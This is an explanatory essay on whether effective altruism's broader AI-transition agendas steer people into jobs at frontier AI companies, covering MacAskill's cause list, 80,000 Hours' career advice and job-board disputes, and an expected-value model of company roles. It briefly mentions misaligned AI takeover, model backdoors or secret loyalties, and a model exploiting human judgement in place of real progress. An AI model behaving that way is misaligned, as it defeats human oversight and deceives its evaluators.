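# Broad AI-transition agendas as a route into frontier AI companies

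## What are broad AI-transition agendas, and why might they lead people into AI companies?

A broad AI-transition agenda is a programme that addresses the whole transition to a world with advanced AI. One part of it is alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend so that they do not act against people. It also covers questions such as who will hold power once machines can do most work, whether people can wrong an AI system, and what values a company should train into its models. Since 2025, some leading figures in effective altruism have argued for such agendas. Critics worry that this shift will send more people to work for the companies building advanced AI, under the label of safety.

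Effective altruism is a movement, dating from around 2010, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. They compare problems, or "cause areas", by how large they are, how tractable they are, and how few people already work on them. The usual cause areas have been global health and development, factory farming, AI safety and biorisk (chiefly engineered pandemics), along with "meta" work on the movement itself. Many members choose careers based on this list, so an argument about what belongs on it can lead people to change employers.

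For a long time, most people in AI safety came from effective altruism (EA) or closely related communities. The field now has its own institutions and training fellowships, such as MATS, which prepare people over weeks or months for jobs in AI safety or governance. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay reposted on the movement's forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once considered themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety.

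Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models, also hire safety staff. Effective altruism's opportunities board lists one example, *AI Safety Fellow*, a four-month paid position doing empirical safety research with mentors from Anthropic. The board tags it both as direct impact on an important cause and as a way to build career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and credentials that make a person more useful in later jobs. Ordinary concern about alignment is enough reason to want this position, even without a broad agenda.

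### Why alignment might not be enough

In March 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, and the researcher Fin Moorhouse published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a long case for the broader view. They argue that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress within a few years, and that aligned AI systems would not by themselves make such a period go well. The paper also sets the high-level agenda of Forethought, a research organisation.

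They argue against what they call the "all or nothing" view, which is common among people who expect superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans). On this view, either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses control, or alignment succeeds and aligned AI solves every other problem.

The case against it starts with how quickly AI could increase research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. In the years up to early 2025, the computing power available for running models grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of given ability fell about tenfold a year. They multiply these trends to estimate that the effective number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI does little of the world's research, but once AI systems do about as much as people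 do, total effort starts to grow at close to the AI rate.

To show how this would affect decisions, they imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People and institutions would have to respond to faster technological change without speeding up much themselves.

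These projections extrapolate trends up to and past the point where AI matches human researchers, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less. The problems would be less urgent if progress accelerated more gradually, but most would remain, because questions about who controls advanced AI and what people owe to it arise at any pace.

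*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that some problems can be left to aligned superintelligence, but gives two reasons not to leave others. Some problems will arise before aligned superintelligence does, and some solutions work only if they are put in place in advance. For example, an agreement to share power has to be made before one party holds all of it.

The list of "grand challenges" keeps takeover by misaligned AI as a substantial and still neglected risk. It also includes new weapons such as engineered pathogens and drone swarms, rulers with automated armies that never disobey, regimes that lock in their values, a scramble for resources in space, mass persuasion by machines, and the moral status of AI. The companies' own choices matter a good deal for the last of these. A developer may build systems that act as if they had feelings because customers like such systems,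 or train systems to deny having feelings because that is convenient.

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose six preparations:

- prevent extreme concentration of power
- make it likelier that politicians and AI company chiefs are competent and accountable
- build AI tools for collective decisions
- clear away obstacles to using advanced AI, for instance in government
- start early on institutions for digital rights and for property in space
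- spread understanding of what may be coming

A frontier company could do some of this, especially the tools. But MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly present such companies as something to guard against, because they think a single company is one of the places where almost all power could end up.

### MacAskill's proposal to the movement

Seven months later, MacAskill (2025) turned the argument into a recommendation for how people should spend their time. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* urged effective altruists to take on "making the transition to a post-AGI society go well" as a major mission. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is, roughly, AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as a human expert. The essay began as a memo for a meeting of the movement's leaders.

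His illustrative menu has sixteen causes. Five are the old ones: global health and development, factory farming, AI safety, biorisk and meta. The eleven additions are:

- AI character, the values and dispositions that a company's written specification and training give to a model
- AI welfare, or digital minds
- the economic and political rights of AIs
- AI-driven persuasion and the damage it may do to public reasoning
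- AI for better reasoning, decision-making and coordination
- the risk of human coups carried out with AI
- democracy preservation
- gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over influence to AI systems bit by bit
- space governance
- s-risks, the risks of suffering on a vast scale
- macrostrategy, the study of which large problems should come first

MacAskill proposed that about 15 per cent of the movement's people should work mainly outside the classic causes for now, rising to 30 per cent or more over time, and that at least half should see such work as something they might move into within a few years. His more contentious claim was that people who go into the new areas are generally worth more to the movement than marginal recruits to technical safety or safety governance. He was comparing one more person in a field with almost nobody in it to one more person in a field with established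 fellowships. Separately, he holds that the AI-related causes other than alignment and biorisk are together at least as big as those two.

Even a person who expects AI takeover may have reason to work on other problems as well, as the philosopher Toby Ord illustrated in a comment on MacAskill's essay. He supposed a 90 per cent chance that misaligned AI takes over, and a 90 per cent chance that people squander most of the future's value even if it does not. The chance of a near-best future is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. Solving either problem completely raises it to 10 per cent, while halving both risks raises it to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30 per cent. MacAskill replied with numbers less favourable to splitting effort, assuming a 90 per cent risk of takeover and a 50 per cent loss of value from everything else. On those assumptions, the future has 5 per cent of its possible value. Ending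 takeover risk would raise that to 50 per cent, while halving both problems would raise it to only about 41 per cent. He still preferred a mixture, because halving two risks is probably easier than eliminating one.

The calculations depend on people today being able to do something about the second problem, which some readers disputed. One commenter, RobertM, argued that once superintelligence exists, humans will no longer be in control, whether the outcome is good or bad, so work on democracy or AI character matters only if it helps produce a friendly superintelligence. Another, cb, agreed that the new fields are important but thought they were so short of mentors and feedback that someone entering early could easily do nothing useful, or do damage.

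MacAskill does not recommend jobs at frontier companies. His practical suggestions concern student groups, reading lists, conferences and online debate. He mentions company pay to explain why the new causes are short of people: a technical safety researcher could start in a high-status job at something like $1 million a year including equity, whereas a public campaigner earns much less and gets "a lot more hate". He concedes that the new fields cannot yet absorb many people, and expects most interested people to start in other careers and switch later. He does not say where they should work in the meantime, and a frontier company is one obvious option.

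### Five kinds of company job

"Working at an AI company" covers very different jobs, and the dispute is hard to follow without distinguishing them. The table sorts these jobs into five kinds and shows which causes from MacAskill's list each kind might plausibly serve. The matching is loose, and MacAskill did not make it.

| Kind of job | What the staff do | Causes it might serve |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Study why models pursue unintended goals, and train and test them so that they do not | AI safety |
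| Other safeguards | Protect models from theft; stop users from turning them to weapons or cyberattacks | Biorisk, AI-enabled coups |
| Policy | Deal with governments; draft the company's own safety rules | Democracy preservation, AI-enabled coups |
| Model behaviour and welfare | Write the specification of a model's character; study whether models have interests | AI character, AI welfare, persuasion |
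| Product or capabilities | Build, run and sell the models | AI for better reasoning, at a stretch |

The last row combines capabilities work and capabilities-adjacent roles. Capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful or brings more powerful ones sooner. A capabilities-adjacent role, for example in product, infrastructure or sales, helps a company build stronger models without building them directly. Several causes on the menu, including space governance, have no obvious place in the table.

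The broad agenda and the companies' own hiring overlap most clearly in work on model behaviour. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was leaving a large funder of AI safety work to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. He conceded a strong objection from the alignment side, that most of the danger of AI takeover comes from models that disobey their specification, which a better specification would not fix. Part of his answer used broad-agenda reasoning to support taking a company job. He argued that the specification also matters for other long-term risks, such as misuse by people seeking power. He also gave reasons unrelated to the broad agenda, including that his skills suited the task and that he wanted to see frontier development up close.

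### Talent, legitimacy and three separate claims

Such moves raise two worries. One is that people who might have worked in charities, universities or government join the companies instead, leaving the places that could check the companies short of talent. The other is that when people known for caring about safety join a company, outsiders may trust it more than it deserves. In the worst case this becomes safety-washing, which means presenting work or an organisation as making AI safer when it has little or no such effect.

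In September 2025, Arden Koehler of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours defended effective altruism's role in a programme wider than technical safety in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (Koehler, 2025). Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, replied that AI safety within effective altruism is "a talent program for Anthropic" and that "make AI go well" is code for the company's agenda. Ben West answered that, in his experience, effective altruists also do a disproportionate share of the unglamorous work elsewhere.

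Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, raised a related fear in a comment on MacAskill's essay. He argued that some of the new problems may be impossible to solve without a pause of decades, and that a movement built around them would create people whose livelihoods and status depend on having answers, which would make a pause harder to agree on. He did not mention company jobs, but the same incentive would apply at least as strongly to a salaried employee. Carlsmith raises both parts of the worry about his own move to Anthropic. He calls the concentration of safety talent there "a real concern" and says he is "biting the bullet" on adding to it. He published his reasons partly so that readers would not take his move as a general endorsement of the company.

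These complaints run together three claims that need different evidence.

That people move into companies is a matter of counting: how many, from where, and into which of the five kinds of job.

It is much harder to show that broad agendas cause the move. High pay, interesting work and concern about alignment also draw people to frontier companies. Elmore wrote her comment two weeks before MacAskill published his list, and she went on to describe people who train for technical safety work and end up at frontier companies. The pull she complains of can exist without a longer list of cause areas. A longer list could even weaken it, if most jobs in the new fields turn out to be outside those companies. Carlsmith's case shows that a broad agenda can be one of someone's reasons for joining, but not that he would have stayed away without it.

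Whether the move does harm depends on its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. If a careful researcher turns Anthropic down, the company may hire someone less careful or leave the post empty, and the researcher may strengthen a regulator or go into finance. Judging the company's overall effect doesn't settle the question. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but says his decision doesn't depend on this, because a person can do good work inside an institution that is harmful on balance. Even if he is right about that, the effect of joining still depends on what the person could have done outside the company.

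## Does a longer list of AI problems make more company jobs count as safety work?

Critics of the broad agenda have mostly made their case in short forum comments. Spelled out step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. People call a job safety work if it helps with at least one problem on their list of AI problems.
2. A longer list lets more jobs at frontier AI companies pass that test.
3. Pay, status and interesting work make people prefer the company jobs to the others that pass.
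4. So people with a longer list take company jobs more often, and they describe what they do there as safety work.

None of this shows that the jobs do harm. To conclude that, a critic would also have to argue that at least some of them do more harm than good by speeding up AI development or strengthening the companies.

### What people call safety work

The leading promoters of the longer list do not call everything on it safety. Koehler explains in a footnote that she writes "make AI go well" because people often take "AI safety" to mean technical work against misalignment, and she also wants to cover digital minds, power grabs and gradual disempowerment. MacAskill also presents his additions as going beyond what people normally mean by AI safety. Either could say that designing a model's character helps the transition go well without calling it a safety job.

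That distinction is easy to lose because MacAskill also wants university AI safety groups to spend more time on the added problems, so some students will first hear about AI character or AI rights at an AI safety meeting. People were also already using the term "AI safety" loosely. RobertM, who works at Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, objected in a comment on MacAskill's essay that many of the "new" areas already have at least a few people working on them under the name of AI safety. Lightcone itself works on AI for better reasoning, which RobertM sees as a way to improve the odds of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. If he is right, part of the longer list is existing work under a new name, and the list adds fewer new jobs than its length suggests.

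Testing a job only by whether it matches the list is a bigger weakness, because almost any job at an AI company helps a little with something and nearly all would pass. For example, an engineer who makes a chatbot respond faster helps its users reason slightly better, and AI for better reasoning is on MacAskill's list. People who asked how much good a job does, compared with the next best use of their time, would turn most of these jobs down however long the list is. MacAskill himself considers how much good the work does, since he defends the new causes by what one more person would add to them. The critics' argument therefore applies to people who use his list more carelessly than he does. There may be many of them, because matching a job to a list is easier than estimating its value.

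### How many more jobs qualify

Adding a problem to a list cannot disqualify a job that already counted, so the number of qualifying company jobs can only rise or stay the same. But this is also true of jobs in charities, universities and government. If most of the newly qualifying jobs are outside companies, someone who picks among qualifying jobs without caring where they are becomes less likely to end up at a company.

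Companies have almost no jobs to advertise in several of the listed areas, such as space governance, and MacAskill says that for many of the new areas the supply of trained people is "almost nonexistent". Outside the companies, the obstacles include a shortage of applicants as well as of money. Eli Rose, whose team at Open Philanthropy funds the building of new fields, commented on the essay that the team was open to funding more of these areas than it received applications for. Such grants suit people who can start something more than those who want an existing job with a manager.

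Companies can offer some people jobs on a broad range of AI problems. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, lists 39 projects he would like to see happen. They extend well beyond alignment and include working out what instructions to give models, studying whether models have preferences, tracking how many users say they are in love with an AI, and stopping anyone from planting secret loyalties in a model. Many of these projects do not need a frontier company, and Karnofsky says that outside groups do excellent work. He argues that someone can now take a job in the field, do what a boss asks and find out whether it worked. A company may have very few jobs in a given area, though. At the time, Anthropic had one full-time employee working on model welfare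 and was hiring another.

### Pay, status and interest

Some people are drawn to companies by the number of openings there, regardless of which problems they care about. Karnofsky suggests that jobseekers list the organisations working on AI safety and sort them by number of openings. He adds that they may want to adjust the results in favour of nonprofits, because sorting alone turns up "too many companies".

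High pay also attracts people to the companies. The highest figure in this debate, MacAskill's figure of about $1 million a year, is for technical safety research, the oldest AI problem on the list. A researcher who left that path for democracy preservation or the rights of AIs would probably give up most of the money. In this respect, a longer list gives people reasons to turn down the best-paid company jobs.

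People were joining the companies, and being criticised for it, well before MacAskill proposed his list. Eevee (2023), in *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a party at which someone jokingly attacked a friend for working at a large AI safety organisation that was also making AI more capable. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a critic called Remmelt complained that the 80,000 Hours job board advertised posts at OpenAI and Anthropic without warning applicants about the companies' past behaviour. In reply to that post, 80,000 Hours said that working at such a company can be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles". The charge of selling out has continued since the agenda broadened. Elmore, in *Read "The moral critic of the AI industry"*, recalls making it against Carlsmith when he joined Anthropic.

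A longer list could still add to the pull of company jobs because of how people choose between options that look equally good. Karnofsky advises people to gather options that could each plausibly be the best, then choose by personal fit and their energy for the work, because estimates of impact become too noisy to separate good options. This is sensible advice for one person, but as more problems count as important, more jobs look about equally good, and excitement decides more careers. MacAskill describes the company roles as exciting, high-status and in the midst of the action, so excitement will often favour them.

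Karnofsky has a conflict of interest in advising on this. He is married to Anthropic's president, as he points out, and has a large financial stake in the company. He also says he does not think everyone who wants to work on AI safety should work there.

### "A talent program for Anthropic"

Koehler thinks that effective altruism can help people resist such incentives. She argues that AI is full of money, hype and power, and that a moral community can reward its members for doing the right thing instead of the cool or profitable thing. The sharpest denial that effective altruism does this is Holly Elmore's "talent program" comment, posted under that essay on 27 September 2025.

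Koehler had praised the movement because its methods and goals are "constantly up for re-negotiation". Elmore answered that Anthropic's agenda is not up for renegotiation. She blamed 80,000 Hours for spreading the idea that the answer is a high-powered job working with AI companies, and said that young members go along with it because they are scared of not seeming elite and sophisticated. On 12 October she added that there is plenty of helpful technical work elsewhere in theory, but "in practice working at a frontier lab is the attractor", and that the movement's culture changes when many of its most talented people work there. In another comment on the essay, David Manheim suggested that this happens through friendships within a single community, which seem to have weakened people's ability to argue about what others should do and to oppose the companies.

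Ben West backed his reply to Elmore with rough numbers from his own experience. Effective altruists usually seemed to make up less than a quarter of the trust and safety teams that handle product misuse at frontier companies. On the least glamorous AI safety projects he had worked on, they made up more than four-fifths. Even if those figures hold generally, they do not refute her, because a quarter of a large company team can be more people than four-fifths of a tiny project.

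Elmore and West both report impressions, and neither separates people who came for alignment from people who came because of a broader list. The list can have caused a move only if the person wants their work to do good, would not have counted the company job as doing good under the old list, and does count it under the new one. These conditions exclude machine learning researchers who already planned to work on alignment at Anthropic and people who would take any well-paid AI job. The people most likely to meet them are philosophers, lawyers and policy specialists, because there was little work for them in a technical agenda.

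If someone wanted the well-paid job anyway, a longer list changes only how the job is described. It takes no talent away from other employers, but it may lead outsiders to trust the company more than they should. Noah Birnbaum, commenting on Koehler's essay, suspected that some people join AI safety for status or future power, perhaps without knowing it. A commenter under Carlsmith's announcement, discussing people who hold AI company equity, made the related point that even honourable people tend to rationalise when it is unclear which actions would reduce the risk. A long list of loosely defined problems probably makes rationalising easier. These are plausible guesses about motives, but neither commenter offers a way to check them.

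### Four company jobs compared

Whether a job counts as safety work is less important than what changes when a particular person takes it. A simple calculation makes the parts visible. Let B be the good that the person would do in the job, A the harm from the faster AI development that the job brings about, and E the good that the person would do in their best job elsewhere. If they decline, the company gives the post to someone else with probability r. Suppose that this other person would speed up development just as much but do only half as much good. The net effect of taking the job is then

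B × (1 − r/2) − A × (1 − r) − E.

The calculation treats faster development as harmful, as the critics do. Someone who welcomes it would count A as a benefit.

The case for a high B is most direct for alignment research, but its A is not zero. Karnofsky notes in the 80,000 Hours interview that training methods meant to prevent unintended model behavior, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, have spread across the industry. Some people argue that this spread shows the methods are really commercial innovations that make AI more useful. He also observes that when safety staff leave a company, it moves capabilities staff to safety work. A new safety hire may therefore free a colleague to go back to building stronger models.

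The value of a policy job at an AI company depends on what the company wants from governments. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic had called for a licensing regime for AI, it would have lost credibility without getting one. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that he would push harder for regulation than Anthropic does. An employee who has to argue for a milder position than their own may help delay strict rules, which would speed up AI development even though they do no engineering. But they may also win a modest rule that would otherwise have failed.

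The case for giving model-behaviour work a high B is that models may one day do most of the world's intellectual labour, so instructions written now could have very large effects. Karnofsky believes that companies can improve these instructions without becoming much less competitive. This makes good instructions easier to adopt, but a model that people like dealing with also attracts customers, which helps fund the next one.

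Product work has a low B and a high A, and the company can probably find someone else to do it. Karnofsky estimates that if everyone who considers AI very dangerous stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because others would take up the investment and much of the talent. He would like slower progress, other things being equal, but thinks such a withdrawal would be bad overall. If he is right about the slowdown, one product engineer declining a job would barely change the pace of progress.

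The table gives invented numbers, in arbitrary units, for these four jobs. The numbers show only how the parts relate to each other.

| Job | Good done (B) | Harm from faster development (A) | Chance that someone else fills the post (r) | Net effect before subtracting E | Net effect if E = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 10 | 2 | 50% | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Policy | 6 | 2 | 80% | 3.2 | −0.8 |
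| Model behaviour | 8 | 3 | 60% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Product | 1 | 8 | 90% | −0.25 | −4.25 |

On these numbers the policy job does some good, but the person would do more elsewhere. The product job is a mistake mainly because the person forgoes 4 units of good from the outside job. Taking the product job adds only 0.8 units of harm from faster development, since someone else would very likely have filled the post. "Someone else would do it anyway" is therefore a poor defence of such a job, because it reduces both the harm and the good the person is responsible for but not the good they forgo by not doing something better.

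If alignment is the only AI problem on the list, one of the four jobs counts as safety work. Adding AI character, democracy preservation and AI for better reasoning makes all four count, though the product job is a stretch. The harm from faster development is still 2, 2, 3 and 8 units, and if the same people hold the same posts, the company builds AI at the same pace. But the jobs labeled as safety work now account for 15 units of that harm instead of 2.

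A longer list can also prevent a mistake. Someone who cares only about alignment might credit the model-behaviour job with 2 units of good instead of 8. They would then calculate its net effect as −3.8 and turn it down. If the other 6 units are real, because the model's character matters for misuse or for public reasoning, turning it down is a mistake that a longer list would have prevented. If they aren't real, the longer list would lead someone to take a job they should turn down. The dispute about broad agendas and company jobs is largely about those 6 units, which nobody can measure yet.

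The calculation leaves out the colleague who returns to capabilities work when a recruit joins the safety team, and the general help that any employee gives an employer. Carlsmith writes that, to a first approximation, employees should expect to strengthen whatever direction their institution is already taking, although he thinks the good in a particular job can outweigh this. If each job's A rises by 2 to allow for such harms, the alignment job remains positive, at 1.5, but the model-behaviour job falls from 0.4 to −0.4. When a job's result is that close to zero, a modest disagreement about the company is enough to change whether it is positive or negative.

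### When the list gives reasons to stay out

Some of the added problems should make people more reluctant to strengthen a frontier company. Anyone who worries about extreme concentration of power has to count a company's growth as a downside in itself, even if it does not bring advanced AI any sooner. Every company job in the table then looks worse to them than it did when misalignment was the only concern, so a longer list can reduce the number of company jobs they are willing to take.

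Concern about concentrated power also gives people reasons to join AI companies. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he hoped to persuade Anthropic to adopt a plan against human power grabs, perhaps as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling risks as its models grow stronger. MacAskill's examples of easy ways to prevent coups carried out with AI include agreements that AI systems should follow the law and audits that check models for backdoors, which are hidden ways to control them. Auditors need access to the models, and the companies decide who gets it. So two people who fear concentrated power can disagree about whether to join Anthropic, and someone who also wants the salary can give a respectable safety argument for joining.

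### Would the new careers make a pause harder to agree on?

In a comment of 11 October 2025 on MacAskill's essay, Wei Dai says he thinks at least one of the new problems probably needs a pause of decades. He gives three examples. Protecting the welfare of AI systems may require an understanding of consciousness. The economics of advanced AI may favour concentrated power whatever people do about it. Defending people against persuasion by machines may first require an account of what good philosophical reasoning is, which he expects to take decades. He fears that unless the movement admits the likely need for a pause early on, people who have built careers on these problems will find it hard to accept that their answers have failed and that the world needs to stop. This worry applies even if none of them join a company.

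MacAskill replied two days later that the aim should be to do as much expected good as possible, and that "solved" or "reduced to an acceptable level" was the wrong standard. He favours slowing down, and in particular pausing once AI reaches human level, but he thinks the first months are worth the most. If the value of a slowdown grows with the logarithm of its length, each doubling adds the same amount, so going from six months to a year is worth as much as going from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve. He believes the returns actually diminish even faster, because there is nothing more to gain from a problem once it is completely solved, and because a short pause already keeps people from being taken by surprise. He also listed ways to make progress without any slowdown, such as training AI systems to work on these problems months earlier than they otherwise would.

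On 20 October Wei Dai answered that his point did not depend on the shape of the curve, but he also disputed the shape. He argued that if several problems all have to be solved, a long pause can be worth more than MacAskill allows. In his example, the chance of solving one problem is f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10), and the chance of solving four such independent problems is f(x)⁴. He does not give a unit for x, but it is natural to read it as years of pause. The chance of solving one problem is 50 per cent with no pause, 75 per cent after ten years and about 88 per cent after twenty, so the second decade adds half as much as the first. The chance of solving all four rises from about 6 per cent to 32 per cent and then 59 per cent, so the second decade adds slightly more than the first.

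MacAskill makes a reasonable case for valuing short slowdowns, and shows that people can do useful work on these problems without waiting for a long pause. But he does not address Wei Dai's point about careers. Whichever curve is correct, a person whose status rests on a programme for AI welfare has a reason to resist concluding that it cannot work in time. Wei Dai offers no evidence that this has happened, and someone who studies such a problem closely might also be the first to see how hard it is and call for a pause.

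The two also disagree about using AI on the new problems. Training a model to reason better about strategy or philosophy makes it more capable, and a frontier company is an obvious place to do it. Such a job could accurately be described as either work on AI for better decision-making or capabilities work. Wei Dai doubts that the training would even help with the intended problem, because people would have to judge the model's answers themselves, and it may be easier for a model to exploit human judgement than to make real progress.

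Other commenters asked why MacAskill does not make slowing down a priority if he favours it. Tristan Katz asked why anyone should be optimistic about making AGI go well but pessimistic about pausing it. In April 2026 Michael Dickens argued that laying the groundwork for a pause at human-level AI deserves at least as high a priority as the top causes on the list. That groundwork would include an international agreement, defined red lines and the tracking of AI chips.

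MacAskill's sixteen causes do not include that groundwork. Adding it would lengthen the list, but most of the jobs it brought in would be in governments, treaty organisations and campaign groups. Carlsmith sets out the argument that such work is better done outside the companies because they have strong incentives to resist restraint. He isn't convinced that this is always true, because a company can also share evidence of danger and support regulation.

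## How has career advice about frontier AI companies changed?

If longer lists of AI problems draw people into frontier AI companies, the effect might be visible in career advice. The main careers adviser in effective altruism is 80,000 Hours, which publishes career reviews, runs a job board and gives free one-to-one advice. Between 2023 and 2026 it focused increasingly on AI, but it also recommended a narrower range of jobs at these companies and strengthened its warnings about them.

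### Eleven experts on capabilities jobs

The advice came partly from a small survey. 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should be open to jobs that also make AI more capable. It chose people it thought were the best informed and who it knew held a range of views. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* gives their answers in full.

The experts wrote short statements instead of choosing from fixed options, so there is no official tally. On a rough count, five favoured at least some capabilities jobs, usually with conditions; three were mostly opposed; and three thought it depended on the work. One expert in favour thought effective altruists worry too much about speeding up AI, because a single engineer usually makes little difference. One who was mostly opposed compared AI companies to firms pulling an asteroid towards Earth in the hope of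 a profit.

Much of the disagreement was about how much one person matters. One expert pointed out that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher enlarges the field by 1/6,000. The expert argued that what that person learns and the influence they gain should outweigh such a small effect on AI progress. Another expert argued that a few top researchers and engineers produce a large share of all progress, so a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities both slows capabilities and speeds up safety. The second argument fits frontier companies better because they hire from the top of the field, so the average conference author is a poor guide to what their recruits contribute.

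The experts also disagreed about how harmful faster progress is. One imagined that humanity survives for five years after inventing AGI, and that some safety problem takes 20 years to solve without AGI to study, or ten years with it. People would then have to start work on the problem well before AGI arrives, and bringing AGI forward would leave them less time. Another thought that spending more on large models now could help, because spending would then grow more slowly around the time AGI arrives, giving the world longer to study systems that are nearly as capable.

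Even some of the favourable experts warned about how working at these companies affects staff. One had seen people there come to believe that alignment will be fairly easy, and blamed motivated reasoning and conformity for much of this. Another would recommend taking a capabilities job to learn skills only if the person keeps friends who worry about AI risk, and taking one to lobby from within only if the job is very senior.

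The survey shows that well-informed people disagreed widely, but it can't show how common each view was. Half of those asked did not answer, and readers can't check whether the others worked for an AI company. 80,000 Hours later ran two more surveys of experts but mentions the results only in passing. For example, it reports that some experts had strong opinions about which company was best but disagreed with each other.

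### The first review, June 2023

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours published a review of jobs at leading AI companies, with the overall recommendation "it's complicated". It thought such a job would be the best option for some readers, and that some of the jobs could do serious harm. It has kept that phrase ever since, but has changed its mind about which jobs the phrase applies to.

The 80,000 Hours review recommended safety research and engineering, information security, and work on a company's policies, both internal ones, such as how to test models for dangers, and those it lobbies governments for. But the review covered much more than safety jobs. 80,000 Hours thought that for someone early in their career, the biggest effect of working at a top company was probably career capital, since a junior employee has little direct impact, good or bad. It also thought many capabilities jobs, especially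 junior ones, would do no harm and might do good.

It held this view even though it judged that advancing AI capabilities broadly was "probably harmful". It gave several reasons for making exceptions. People have a poor record of predicting which research will help safety. A careful company that moves fast may keep careless ones out of the field. More useful models may help people reduce risks. If progress slows now while the world's computing power keeps growing, a later breakthrough could have larger and more sudden effects.

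80,000 Hours guessed that it should sometimes recommend jobs that could harmfully advance AI capabilities, but said it could easily change its mind.

Unless readers felt "awesome" about the company, 80,000 Hours advised them not to make the training of very large models more efficient and to be wary of marketing, commercialisation and fundraising. It also advised them to keep in touch with people outside the company who care about safety, to be ready to leave, and to have enough savings to last six to twelve months. Much of this advice came from the anonymous experts. The list of training improvements to avoid closely follows one expert's answer, and the idea that employees can be a company's "conscience" follows another's.

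80,000 Hours gave little advice on which company to choose, saying only that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed to take existential risk more seriously than the rest. When a reader asked for more guidance because the choice seemed important, 80,000 Hours replied that it had no confident view beyond that.

### The dispute over the job board

The review set out its considerations over several thousand words, but a jobseeker could click straight from the job board to a company's application page. Remmelt Ellen, whose 2024 attack on company safety research the previous section mentioned, had objected privately to 80,000 Hours in May 2023 that the board listed OpenAI and Anthropic posts under AI safety although some had no visible connection to it. One OpenAI job was IT support for the office's computers and audiovisual equipment. Anthropic wanted a product manager to find uses for its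 models and a "prompt engineer and librarian" to document how customers could best use them.

Ellen also complained that the companies were racing each other, and that safety staff could help a company look responsible and so avoid stricter rules. Ellen thought the lack of warnings mattered because perhaps half of the job board's audience did not know how the companies had behaved. 80,000 Hours removed one listing, for a software engineer, because the job looked more focused on capabilities than when first listed. Ellen thought little else had changed and made the complaint public nine months later.

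Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 2023 review, replied publicly, defending even the non-safety listings. A colleague added that the board had linked each company's description to the review since June 2023, but staff had accidentally removed the links a few weeks earlier. The accident supported Ellen's argument that advice on a separate page was a weak safeguard. Ellen had asked how many applicants read the review before applying, but 80,000 Hours did not give a figure.

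The revised version of 80,000 Hours' review, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), describes events at OpenAI that then changed the argument. In spring 2024 several senior people left OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on aligning AI far more capable than humans. They said they had lacked support, and OpenAI had reportedly not given the team the 20 per cent of its computing power that it had publicly promised. OpenAI dissolved the team. The public also learned that OpenAI had used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or even mentioning the agreements.

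In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (3 July 2024), Raymond Arnold, writing as Raemon, called for the board and similar services to remove OpenAI entirely. He considered the company manipulative and reckless, and thought it had failed to give real priority to preventing catastrophe. He accepted that a few people might do good there, but thought they would need unusual skill at keeping their own judgement under pressure and were unlikely to find the job through an advertisement. He objected to steering people with little background knowledge into company jobs, but not to long articles that weigh up those jobs. He also thought the board should not advertise Anthropic jobs, but considered that case less clear.

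Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would put existential safety first. But he argued that listing a job does not endorse the employer. After the news from OpenAI, the board had stopped listing OpenAI jobs with a looser connection to safety and kept only those in information security and direct safety work, a small fraction of the jobs the company advertised.

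Barnes's defence is strongest for information security jobs. Even a reckless company does not want competitors to steal its models, and the public is safer if nobody steals them, so the work is useful whatever the company's motives. Arnold still leaned towards removing those jobs but did not insist. The value of safety research depends more on what the company does with it. Barnes thought it worth doing even where capabilities teams have more power. Arnold replied that OpenAI could label almost any job "alignment", and guessed with 60 per cent confidence that one post listed as "alignment science" was really capabilities work.

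When asked what would change his mind, Barnes said he would consider dropping a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if OpenAI rewrote its stated goal to be less about safety. Both tests are easy to apply, but a team that publishes useful research while spending most of its time on products could keep passing them for a long time.

One commenter questioned who would benefit from the listings, arguing that OpenAI was the best-known AI company in the world and that a person who learned from 80,000 Hours that it was hiring was unlikely to be right for its safety team. The commenter made an exception for security specialists, who might not think of applying to an AI company. Another commenter suggested splitting the job board into one section for employers that 80,000 Hours is happy to endorse and another for useful jobs at more doubtful employers.

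Over the following month, the board stopped saying that it "recommended" specific OpenAI positions and said instead that it "posted" them. On the pages of all three leading companies, it also replaced a link to "considerations" with a link to "concerns about doing harm", and it added a note to OpenAI's page about the company's treatment of staff. Arnold called the result an improvement, though not the removal he had asked for. In November 2026 the board still listed the companies together with charities and government bodies.

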